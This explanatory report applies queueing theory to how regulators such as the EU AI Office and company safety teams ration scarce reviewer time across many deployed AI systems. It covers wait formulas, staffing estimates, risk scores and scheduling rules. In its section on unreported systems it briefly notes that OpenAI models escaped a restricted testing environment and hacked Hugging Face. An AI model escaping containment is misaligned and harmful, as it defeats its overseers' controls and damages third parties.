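# Allocating Scarce Oversight Attention Across Many Deployed AI Systems

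## Why oversight can be studied as a queue

AI oversight is the work of examining AI systems, judging whether they are safe enough to use, and restricting those that are not. Public regulators do part of this work, and internal safety teams at companies that build or use AI do the rest by testing and monitoring their own company's systems. Both depend on a small number of qualified people. Oversight attention is the time those people can spend examining systems and acting on what they find. When there are more deployed systems (AI models and products in use, including use inside the company that built them) than reviewers can examine, regulators and safety teams have to choose how to spend that time. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with work waiting for limited capacity, gives a way to reason about that choice.

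The European Union's AI Office is one regulator in this position. It enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists, in order of severity, the three main powers the office has held since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if necessary), and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph considers the office significantly under-resourced for this mandate. Its safety unit has a little over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

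That unit receives work from several sources. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one tool for complaints, another for whistleblowers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 outside experts can also raise alerts that lead to an evaluation. The office also creates work for itself when it requests information, because someone has to read the replies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

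Microsoft's internal reviewers face the same problem at a larger volume. According to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release between July 2025 and June 2026, and reviewers handled more than 450 cases of "Sensitive Use", such as systems that affect access to healthcare. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, or roughly one for every 25 cases submitted. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reported that the number of products and the widening range of risks had already made fully manual testing impractical.

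### The waiting formula

The cases waiting for a reviewer form a review queue, and four quantities describe it. The arrival rate is the number of new cases per unit of time; Microsoft's 2,500 cases a year come to about 48 a week. The service time is the reviewer time one case takes. Utilisation is the reviewer hours demanded divided by the reviewer hours available. The backlog is the number of cases waiting at a given moment.

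*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models teams that check AI-generated work. It counts as "available" only the capacity of the scarce reviewing layer, such as senior reviewers or a few specialists, not total headcount. A company with hundreds of safety staff but only one expert on biological weapons has a single-server queue for biological risks.

For such a queue, the mean wait before a review begins is

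mean wait = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × s

where u is utilisation, s is the mean service time, and v is the squared coefficient of variation of the service time: the standard deviation divided by the mean, then squared. In words, the mean wait is a congestion factor times a variability factor times the length of an average review. Felix Pollaczek published the underlying result in 1930, and Bartolucci and Vivo use this form of it. It holds when cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and when utilisation is below one.

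The formula follows from the two parts of a new case's wait. First, any review already under way has to finish. The reviewer is busy a fraction u of the time, and the unfinished part of a review in progress averages s(1 + v)/2, so this part of the wait averages u × s(1 + v)/2. Second, the reviewer has to clear the cases already in line. By a general result called Little's law, their average number is the arrival rate times the mean wait W, and each takes an average of s to review. Since the arrival rate times s is the utilisation u, this part averages uW. Adding the two parts gives W = u × s(1 + v)/2 + uW, and solving for W gives the formula.

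Suppose a review takes two weeks on average, so that the reviewer can complete 26 a year.

| Utilisation | New cases a year | Mean wait, v = 1 | Mean backlog, v = 1 | Mean wait, v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 8 weeks | 3 cases | 20 weeks |
| 90% | 23 | 18 weeks | 8 cases | 45 weeks |
| 95% | 25 | 38 weeks | 18 cases | 95 weeks |

The congestion factor, u/(1 − u), is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Most of this increase comes from the shrinking slack, 1 − u. Going from 90% to 95% halves the slack and so roughly doubles the wait. The top and bottom rows differ by about four cases a year, which add 30 weeks to the average wait when v = 1. Keeping the wait at 8 weeks requires leaving the reviewer idle one week in five, which a manager may mistake for overstaffing.

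The variability factor, (1 + v)/2, equals one when the standard deviation of review times equals their mean. When v = 4, the standard deviation is twice the mean. This happens, for example, if 16 of every 17 reviews take one week and the other takes 18. The average review still takes two weeks, but the wait at 90% utilisation rises from 18 weeks to 45 because long reviews take up so much of the reviewer's time. They account for 18 of every 34 working weeks, so a case that arrives while the reviewer is busy is more likely than not to arrive during a long review. Such a mixture is plausible in AI oversight, where one queue may hold both a minor product feature and a general-purpose model.

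Variability can also undo a gain in speed. Bartolucci and Vivo compare people who do a task by hand with people who check an AI draft of it. In their illustrative case, the AI route cuts the mean human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, but some errors escape the check and need long repairs later, which raises v from 0.10 to 1.25. At one task every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of about 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. The AI route gives the shorter wait only above about 0.76 tasks an hour, where the manual queue is near its limit. An oversight team that automates the first pass of its reviews could also end up with longer waits, and it would miss them if it tracked only average review time.

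Service time affects the wait both directly, as a term in the formula, and through utilisation. If every review in the example took one week instead of two, with the same arrivals, utilisation would fall from 90% to 45% and the wait from 18 weeks to less than one. This makes shorter reviews very tempting, even if they miss problems.

When utilisation is one or more, the queue is in overload and the formula no longer applies. For example, with 30 new cases a year and capacity for 26, the backlog grows by four cases a year until somebody changes the arrivals, the reviews or the staff.

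### How literally to take the numbers

Cases wait less time for a team of interchangeable reviewers than for a lone reviewer at the same utilisation. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf), applies the queueing formula for several servers to escalation, the passing of a case from an automated check to a human. In that model, the mean wait is the probability that a new case has to wait, divided by the difference between the team's maximum completion rate and the arrival rate. With five interchangeable reviewers, two-week reviews, v = 1 and 90% utilisation, the mean wait is about three weeks instead of 18. The wait still rises steeply near full utilisation, and utilisation must still stay below one. *SARC* also points out that the designer of an AI system chooses the escalation rule, which sets the arrival rate, a fact that the bank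 and drug comparisons can obscure. Whether a human is effectively "in the loop" then depends on whether a reviewer is free when the case arrives, which an organisation can measure.

The numbers are also long-run averages for a queue whose arrival rate and staffing stay constant. A queue at 95% utilisation with two-week reviews takes many years to settle at its average wait of 38 weeks, and hardly any AI team will keep the same workload for that long. A new team may therefore record short waits for a year or two while its backlog builds. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements, or for judging whether a queue will grow or shrink, than for predicting next quarter's wait.

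The formula also does not determine which cases should wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for governing AI output in fields where errors have severe consequences, has reviewers take submissions in the order they arrive. Reviewers could instead take the most dangerous case first. That case then waits less and others wait longer, but the average wait stays the same as long as the order does not depend on how long each review will take. For a safety team, which cases wait may matter more than the average.

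### One-off review and repeated examination

Drug regulators mostly do one-off review. A company submits an application with its trial results and may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. The agency keeps watching for side effects afterward, but it does most of its reviewing before the first sale. The application enters the queue once and leaves with a decision. While it waits, patients go without the drug, whether it would have helped or harmed them.

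Bank supervision consists mostly of repeated examinations. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by economists who studied Federal Reserve examiners, distinguishes supervision from regulation by the information each uses. Regulation uses "hard" information, such as whether a bank holds enough capital. Supervision adds "soft" information, such as whether the bank's risk managers have a say in important decisions, and continues for as long as the bank operates. The bank stays open while examiners monitor it, form a judgement that may be wrong in either direction, and intervene if they see cause. A shortage of examiners can therefore lead to longer gaps between examinations or fewer hours at each, rather than a line of applicants. When some banks are in distress, for instance, examiners spend fewer hours on small banks elsewhere in the district.

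It is easy to underestimate how much work repeated examination adds. Suppose the reviewer who can complete 26 two-week reviews a year works for a company that releases ten systems a year, each used for three years. If the reviewer examines each system once, before release, utilisation is 38%. If the reviewer also examines each system on the first and second anniversaries of its release, the load rises from ten reviews in the first year to 20 in the second and 30 in the third, which exceeds the reviewer's capacity even though the company still releases ten systems a year. Problems found after release add to the load. Bartolucci and Vivo treat errors that escape review as a second stream of arrivals, which past reviews produce and which can congest a queue even when new cases arrive at a steady rate.

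AI oversight involves both kinds of work, often done by the same people. Microsoft reviews products before release and monitors them afterwards, and it describes a shift from "point-in-time assessments toward continuous governance". The AI Office's powers are closer to the bank model. A provider does not need the office's approval to release a general-purpose model, but the office can investigate and restrict one already on the market. When the same reviewers do both kinds of work, pre-release cases have an advantage that has little to do with risk, because a product team with a launch date will press for an answer, while a system that has run quietly for a year creates no such pressure.

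### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Economists have measured the effects of scarce attention on the review of banks and drugs. AI systems differ from banks and drugs in at least four ways, each of which affects how much of this evidence applies to them.

AI systems change after review. An AI product can get a new underlying model, new tools or new permissions in an afternoon. An approved drug, by contrast, keeps the composition that the agency examined. Banks do change, which is one reason examiners return, but a bank seldom becomes a different institution between visits. Microsoft says that the risk of agents depends on how their behaviour develops "through use and memory", so an AI system may also drift without any update from its developer. Completed reviews therefore go out of date. If a company replaces a system every 12 weeks and the average wait for review is 18 weeks, the reviewer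 will usually start on a version that is no longer in use. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, which in queueing terms means that some finished cases return to the queue.

When many products use copies of the same model, it is unclear whether a case in the queue should be the model or each product. Microsoft's image model MAI-Image-2 runs inside Bing Image Creator, and customers can also build it into their own applications. One review of the model could save work on every product that contains it, but it cannot replace the product reviews. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A flaw missed in the model also reaches all the products at once. A regulator can recall a drug that exists in millions of copies,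 but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

Shared models also violate the formula's assumption that cases arrive independently. When a developer updates a model used in 50 products, 50 cases may need review in the same week. The usual correction, which John Kingman published in 1961, replaces the variability factor (1 + v)/2 with (a + v)/2, where a is the squared coefficient of variation of the time between arrivals. With a = 4 and v = 1, the wait at 90% utilisation is about 45 weeks, the same as for very uneven reviews. Even this estimate is too low if the bursts are linked, because Kingman's approximation still assumes that each gap between arrivals is independent of the last.

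The harms from AI systems are less well measured. Drug trials count deaths and recoveries, and accountants can add up the losses from a bank failure, but economists writing in Liberty Street Economics still find it nearly impossible to tell from a single failure whether the supervisors erred or the bank was unlucky. AI reviewers have even weaker evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the harms of AI products pervasive but difficult to measure, and Microsoft researchers found significant validity gaps in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations where one AI system grades another. An organisation can know to the day how long systems wait for review and still be unable to estimate how much harm a week of waiting causes. Without that estimate, it cannot work out how many reviewers to hire, or show that an hour spent on one system would have done more good on another.

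Many AI reviewers also have no legal power to hold a release. The US government's framework for testing the most advanced models is voluntary, and the White House had still not published it in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the federal division that assesses the models is "tiny" and has no permanent leader. Authority varies within companies. At Microsoft, the red team looks for risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them.

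This changes what the waiting formula measures. Nobody can buy a drug during an 18-week wait for approval, but an AI system whose developer need not wait for the reviewer is used unexamined for those 18 weeks, so the backlog counts unexamined systems already in use. Evidence from drug approval on the cost of delay therefore applies most directly to reviewers who can stop a launch, such as an internal safety team with a veto. Bank supervision is a closer guide for reviewers who cannot, since a bank also stays open while it waits for the examiner.

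## Counting the systems, the work and the reviewers

To work out its utilisation, a regulator or safety team first needs an inventory of the systems it is responsible for, with enough detail to estimate how many hours each will take. People often disagree about what counts as one system, and the answer can change the workload severalfold.

### What counts as one system

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, counts training runs. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. This keeps the list short, though Epoch AI concedes that some variants it leaves out could be significant in their own right.

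Other inventories use other units. US federal agencies list "use cases", so one model can appear many times if an agency uses it for many purposes. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, US bank regulators told banks to list their models, which they defined as methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. A list based on that definition could include a credit formula in a spreadsheet and leave out a chatbot.

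Suppose a developer has one large model, which it updates four times a year. It sells ten products that use the model, and customers have built 200 agents on it. All the figures below are assumptions.

| Unit | Cases a year | Hours per case | Reviewer hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Version | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Product | 10 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Agent | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Incident report | 60 | 5 | 300 |

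The same developer's heaviest load is 13 times its lightest. Agents are the hardest to count. A customer can create one in minutes by giving a model new tools and instructions, and a company that counted every running copy would get a different total each hour. Counting configurations is more practical, where a configuration is a model with a particular set of tools and permissions, however many copies are running. Incident reports take little work to handle in this example, but they mostly arrive after something has gone wrong.

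The EU's AI Office oversees both models and AI systems. It supervises general-purpose models, and the European Commission also makes it responsible for enforcing the transparency rules and the bans on certain practices when the same company provides both the model and the AI system built on it. The office also covers AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest. The office can therefore have both a model case and a product case for a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority handles another company's chatbot built on the same model.

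### Models above the legal threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This category includes models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Regulators can count training compute, though it is a crude measure of danger.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass such thresholds. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last column is the difference between successive medians.

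| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP | New models above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | – |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 22 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 32 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 40 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 48 |

In its first months, the forecast was close to Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. But Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, so the true number may have been well above that midpoint.

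Evidence for 2026 is thinner. Kumar and Manning expected between zero and five models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year, with a median of two. According to an overview of Epoch AI's data that includes polling from July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This fits the forecast but is a weak test of it, because developers often do not disclose their computing power. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement provides less support than agreement between two independent forecasts would.

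The number of models above the threshold also differs from the AI Office's caseload. Some Chinese models will never be offered in Europe, and Kumar and Manning's totals are cumulative, so they still include models that developers have withdrawn. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on its own duties, and the totals don't count such modifications.

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Most of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list fall into that group. Those still on the market will all come fully under the rules on the same day, and this kind of bunching lengthens queues.

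A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing power grows. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Under this threshold, the median number of models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year through 2028. That would be much easier for a regulator to staff for, but a model would drop out of scope because larger models had been trained, even if it was as dangerous as before.

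### Incident reports

Incidents have grown faster than most inventories. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) analysed the OECD's AI incident monitor, which recorded about 20 incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023 and a peak of 844 in early 2024. Their data end in October 2024. Their projections for 2030 range from fewer incidents than in 2024 to more than 2,500 a month, which is too wide a range to plan staffing around.

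These figures cover all kinds of AI worldwide, so no single regulator would have to handle every incident. But at 500 incidents a month, spending just one hour reading each would take 6,000 hours a year.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to the work they bring. To simulate a supervisor's inbox, Cebrian and colleagues assumed 25 reports a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and five from experts. They gave each source its own distribution of work per report, and the averages work out to about 5 units for a user report, 9 for a crowdsourced one and 26 for an expert one. Expert reports then make up 12% of arrivals but about 35% of the work, roughly as much as all the user reports together. The exact shares are not reliable, because the researchers chose these values to resemble earlier studies qualitatively and did not measure them at a regulator. Still, a supervisor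 that plans by counting reports seems likely to be short of staff if the mix shifts towards difficult ones.

### The reviewers and what they can do

The best-documented AI oversight team is the AI Office's safety unit, and even its size is uncertain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put it at 36 people in late July. The New York Times put it at about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The difference may come from who was counted rather than from growth, since Agence Europe had reported a figure of over 40 before the office's enforcement powers took effect in August. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them had joined the safety unit on top of its existing staff, it would have had more than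 70 people by September, rather than about 40.

The AI Office's safety staff has not grown much, though the office as a whole has. In early 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people in the office, around 30 of them assigned to implementing the AI Act. He put the UK's AI Safety Institute at over 150. The AI Office now has more than 140 people. The group of 30 and today's safety unit may not cover exactly the same jobs.

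The AI Office's powers determine how much work a case can involve. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict them, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only for concerns that the dialogues do not settle.

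The formal requests sent on 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including their number and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

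Reading a provider's declaration takes much less time than checking it. In an open letter that Uuk describes in the same newsletter, three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for instance the ones about computing power and test results. If a declaration takes 40 hours to read, the office could read one for each of the 77 models in the 2026 forecast in about 3,100 hours. Testing the same models at 800 hours each would take 61,600 hours.

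### From people to reviews

A rough calculation shows how far a given staff will go. Suppose each person works 1,500 hours a year and spends 60% of them on cases, with the rest going to meetings, training, guidance and hiring. Suppose also that a deep review takes 800 hours, or about five people for a month. Then

reviews a year = people × 1,500 × 0.6 / 800

so 36 people, with 32,400 hours for cases, can complete about 40 reviews a year.

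Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have called for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article on the unit's size. On the same assumptions, 160 people could complete 180 reviews a year.

The assumed hours per review matter more than whether the unit has 36 people or 40. Four more people would add between four and five reviews a year. Cutting each review from 800 hours to 700 would add almost six, though the shorter reviews might miss something.

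Reviewing each of the 32 models in the 2026 forecast once, in its first year, takes 25,600 hours, or 79% of the time that 36 people have for cases. That sounds comfortable, but it leaves out every model released earlier. Repeat examinations add

repeat hours a year = number of systems × hours each / years between examinations

Suppose a repeat examination takes 300 hours and all 45 models released by the end of 2025 are still in use. The last column of the table shows how many people would be needed to keep utilisation at or below 80%, where waits are still moderate.

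| Repeat examinations | Repeat hours a year | Total hours | Utilisation with 36 people | People needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25,600 | 79% | 36 |
| Every three years | 4,500 | 30,100 | 93% | 42 |
| Every two years | 6,750 | 32,350 | almost 100% | 45 |
| Every year | 13,500 | 39,100 | 121% | 55 |

Three years is a long time to leave an AI model unexamined, yet even checking each model that rarely raises the unit's utilisation enough to cause long waits. Annual checks overload the unit. The totals exclude incident reports, complaints and products. Reading 500 incident reports a month would add 19 percentage points to the utilisation in each row.

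The same method gives a rough test of the call for 160 staff. The median forecast for 2028 implies 48 new models and 117 older ones. With repeat examinations every two years and 80% utilisation, the unit would need 78 people. AI Founders expects systematic enforcement to become realistic at about that size, once the team reaches 80, half of the proposed 160. At the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, with 105 new models and 201 older ones, the unit would need 159 people. A staff of 160 is therefore more than enough if growth follows the median and only just enough if growth is fast. Both conclusions hold only if the office counts models and not versions or products. The load would presumably be higher by 2030.

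Company safety teams can do the same calculation. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI cases a year would keep 28 people busy at ten hours per case, or 139 people at 50 hours per case.

### When a few specialists set the limit

These figures are too optimistic because they are calculated as if all reviewers were interchangeable. Suppose that only three of the 36 people, all biologists, can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and that each deep review needs 100 hours of their time. Together they have 2,700 hours a year, so the unit can complete 27 reviews, not 40. With 32 new models to review, utilisation is 79% for the unit as a whole and 119% for its biologists. Hiring one more biologist would raise the number of reviews the unit can complete to 36, while hiring 20 more generalists would leave it at 27.

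To find how many reviews a team can complete, a manager divides the hours available in each skill by the hours of that skill one review needs, and takes the smallest result.

The AI Office may well have this problem. Agence Europe reported that most of the staff in its safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. But the systemic risks the office covers also include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Filling the gaps is slow. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that even if the office could hire more people, the pool of European AI talent is very small.

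A single senior post can also be a bottleneck. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post of safety unit head was vacant from the AI office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. The office still had no lead scientific adviser at that point, but has since appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford. If every serious decision needs one such person's approval, cases can pile up at the last step however many reviewers work on the earlier ones.

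New staff may also come with new duties. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the office planned to hire 53 more people to take on more of the Act's enforcement and to run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. Those hires increase the headcount but may not add time for reviewing the models the office already supervises.

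### Systems missing from the list

An inventory can also understate the load because it omits some systems. The AI Office depends on providers to report their own models. *Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. The Commission can designate a model it was not told about, but only after finding out that the model exists.

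Outsiders can give only limited help with that. When a developer does not publish enough about its training, Epoch AI estimates the computing power used from the model's test scores. In checks on models with known values, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear to be below the threshold. The AI Office can demand the real figure from a provider, but it first has to identify which providers to ask.

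Other systems are missing from inventories because the rules exclude them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called this a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. An inventory of released models would not have included these models, even though they did real damage to another company. Internal safety teams similarly miss AI tools that employees connect to company data without registering them.

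Missing a few systems in the count can make utilisation look much lower than it is. If the office knows of 32 new models a year and can review about 40, its utilisation is about 79%. If it should also be reviewing eight models that nobody has reported, the true figure is 99%, which leaves almost no capacity for repeat examinations. The error won't show up in the backlog, because unreported systems are not in the queue. Finding those eight models would lengthen the office's recorded waits, so a manager judged on waiting times has little reason to look for them.

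## Ranking systems and choosing the next case

A team that cannot examine every system has to triage, deciding which cases to review, in what order and how deeply. Most teams give each system a risk score and then use an ordering rule to choose the next case. The rule matters as well as the scores, because a team with accurate scores can still review systems in a wasteful order.

### What goes into a risk score

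A risk score usually combines likelihood (how often a system fails in a harmful way), severity (how much harm one failure does) and exposure (how much people use the system). When each has natural units, the score is their product:

expected harm per week = failures per use × harm per failure × uses per week

Suppose system A is a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million conversations a week. One conversation in 100,000 does harm, and each harmful conversation counts as 1 unit, so A's expected harm is 100 units a week. System B summarises patient records 3,000 times a week. One summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, and each error counts as 10 units, so B's expected harm is 30 units a week. B's expected harm per use is a thousand times higher, but A ranks higher because people use it far more.

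Reviewers rarely know these numbers, so many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. This can distort the ranking. Suppose each extra point stands for a tenfold increase. A rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, severity 5) and a moderate risk (likelihood 3, severity 3) then have the same expected harm, but multiplying gives the catastrophe a 5 and the moderate risk a 9. On such scales, reviewers should add the ratings, which gives both risks a 6.

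### The variables that regulators use

The EU's AI Act ranks AI systems by their use into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses come next and include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Limited-risk systems mainly have to meet transparency rules, and the Act does not regulate minimal-risk systems. These levels are risk tiers, meaning classes of systems that receive the same scrutiny because someone has judged them similarly dangerous.

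A system's use is a better guide to how severe a harm would be than to how likely it is or how many people it would affect. A CV-sorting tool is high-risk whether one small firm uses it or thousands of employers do. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so most of the work this tier will create for national authorities is still to come.

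The Act assesses general-purpose models by capability instead of use. It uses a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a proxy for capability, and the Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists criteria for those decisions, including the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. In its answers to common questions about AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. These criteria come closer to a full risk score than training compute does, but someone has to assess them for each model, whereas a provider can report compute as a single number.

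US bank examiners rate banks with a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). They set the overall grade by judgement rather than by averaging the component grades. The overall grade describes the bank's condition more than the damage its failure would do, so supervisors also consider a bank's size when they decide how many hours to spend on it.

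The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses drug factories for routine inspection using a single score that covers likelihood, severity and exposure. The FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018) describes the method used by its drug centre, CDER. Likelihood factors include a factory's compliance history, recalls, reports of defects and the time since its last inspection. A 2022 law added the compliance record of the country or region. Severity depends on the product, for instance whether it has to be sterile and how close an effective dose is to a harmful one. Exposure is an estimate of how many patients receive the factory's drugs.

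| Scheme | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systems | Inferred from use | Use | Not counted | Four tiers |
| AI Act, models | Training compute, as a sign of capability | Training compute, as a sign of capability | Number of users, in individual decisions | Two tiers |
| US bank ratings | Six components of a bank's condition | Partly reflected in the components | Size, considered separately | Five grades |
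| FDA factory model | Compliance history, recalls, time since inspection | Type of drug | Patients reached | Ranked list |

The difference shown in the last column affects how a shortage of reviewers shows up. Tiers fix the standard of scrutiny and let the workload vary, so a regulator with too few staff builds up a backlog. The FDA instead ranks factories and gives its inspectors only as many sites as they can visit. If it lost half its inspectors, the list would be half as long, and no backlog would form, but the factories left unvisited would include riskier ones than those it skips now.

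The FDA makes two exceptions to ranking by score. A factory that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. Factories whose last inspection called for official action come off the list, because enforcement staff decide when to return to them. An AI team could use both exceptions. A new AI system may have a clean record only because nobody has looked at it, and a system already under investigation does not need to be ranked for routine review.

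### Stale scores, thresholds and disagreement

A score can become outdated as a system or its use changes. If use of system B doubles every six months, its weekly harm grows from 30 units to 120 in a year, more than A caused at the start, but its recorded score is still 30. The FDA guards against this by adding new recalls and defect reports to its model and by reviewing the factors and their weights every year. It also checks statistically whether the factors correlate with outcomes. AI systems change faster than factories, so a team overseeing AI systems would need to rescore a system after every substantial update, or when its use passes a set level.

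The cut-off between tiers can also become outdated. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. An outdated threshold adds cases to the queue without anyone deciding that they deserve attention.

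Any cut-off also treats similar systems differently. Two models trained with 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP are probably about equally dangerous, but only the second automatically faces the extra duties. A developer can plan a training run to stop just short of the cut-off. If a top-tier review takes 800 hours and a lower-tier check takes 20, a tiny change in a system's score can change its review time fortyfold. A team can reduce these effects by adding intermediate tiers or by examining some of the systems just below the cut-off.

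Raters also disagree about the same institution. Many US state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so economists can compare how the two grade the same banks. In 2014, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, so a bank's grade depends partly on which examiner it gets. AI reviewers lack the common scale and decades of practice that bank examiners have, so they probably don't agree more than bank examiners do. An AI team could measure the disagreement with little effort by having two people independently score the same 30 systems.

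### Ordering rules

First come, first served and random order both work without scores, but neither gives dangerous systems priority. First come, first served seems fair, and developers can predict roughly when their review will start. With random order, nobody gains by submitting early, but an unlucky case can wait a very long time.

If reviewers always take the case with the highest risk score first, they may never reach the systems at the bottom of a busy queue. A mixed rule reserves some attention for each type of risk, so that a run of security cases, for example, does not crowd out privacy cases.

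The choice of rule matters most when the queue is long. Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, points out that scheduling has its greatest effect near full capacity. When reviewers are less busy, they have few waiting cases to choose from.

None of these rules accounts for how long a review will take. Suppose A takes ten weeks to review, because a chatbot has so many uses, and B takes one week. One reviewer handles both, and each system keeps causing harm until its review ends.

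| Order | A's harm | B's harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 weeks × 100 = 1,000 | 11 weeks × 30 = 330 | 1,330 |
| B first | 11 weeks × 100 = 1,100 | 1 week × 30 = 30 | 1,130 |

Taking the riskier system first costs 200 units more. It makes B wait ten weeks at 30 units a week, a cost of 300, whereas taking B first makes A wait one week at 100 units, a cost of 100. In general, if c is the harm per week of delay and s is the review time, B should go first when

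c(B) × s(A) > c(A) × s(B), which is the same as c(B)/s(B) > c(A)/s(A)

The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a line. If the case with the lower ratio, c/s, is in front, swapping the two reduces the total harm and leaves every other case's wait unchanged. Repeating the swaps puts the whole line in order of c/s, highest first. B's ratio is 30 and A's is 10, so B goes first. Queueing theorists call this the c-mu rule because they write the service rate, 1/s, as mu.

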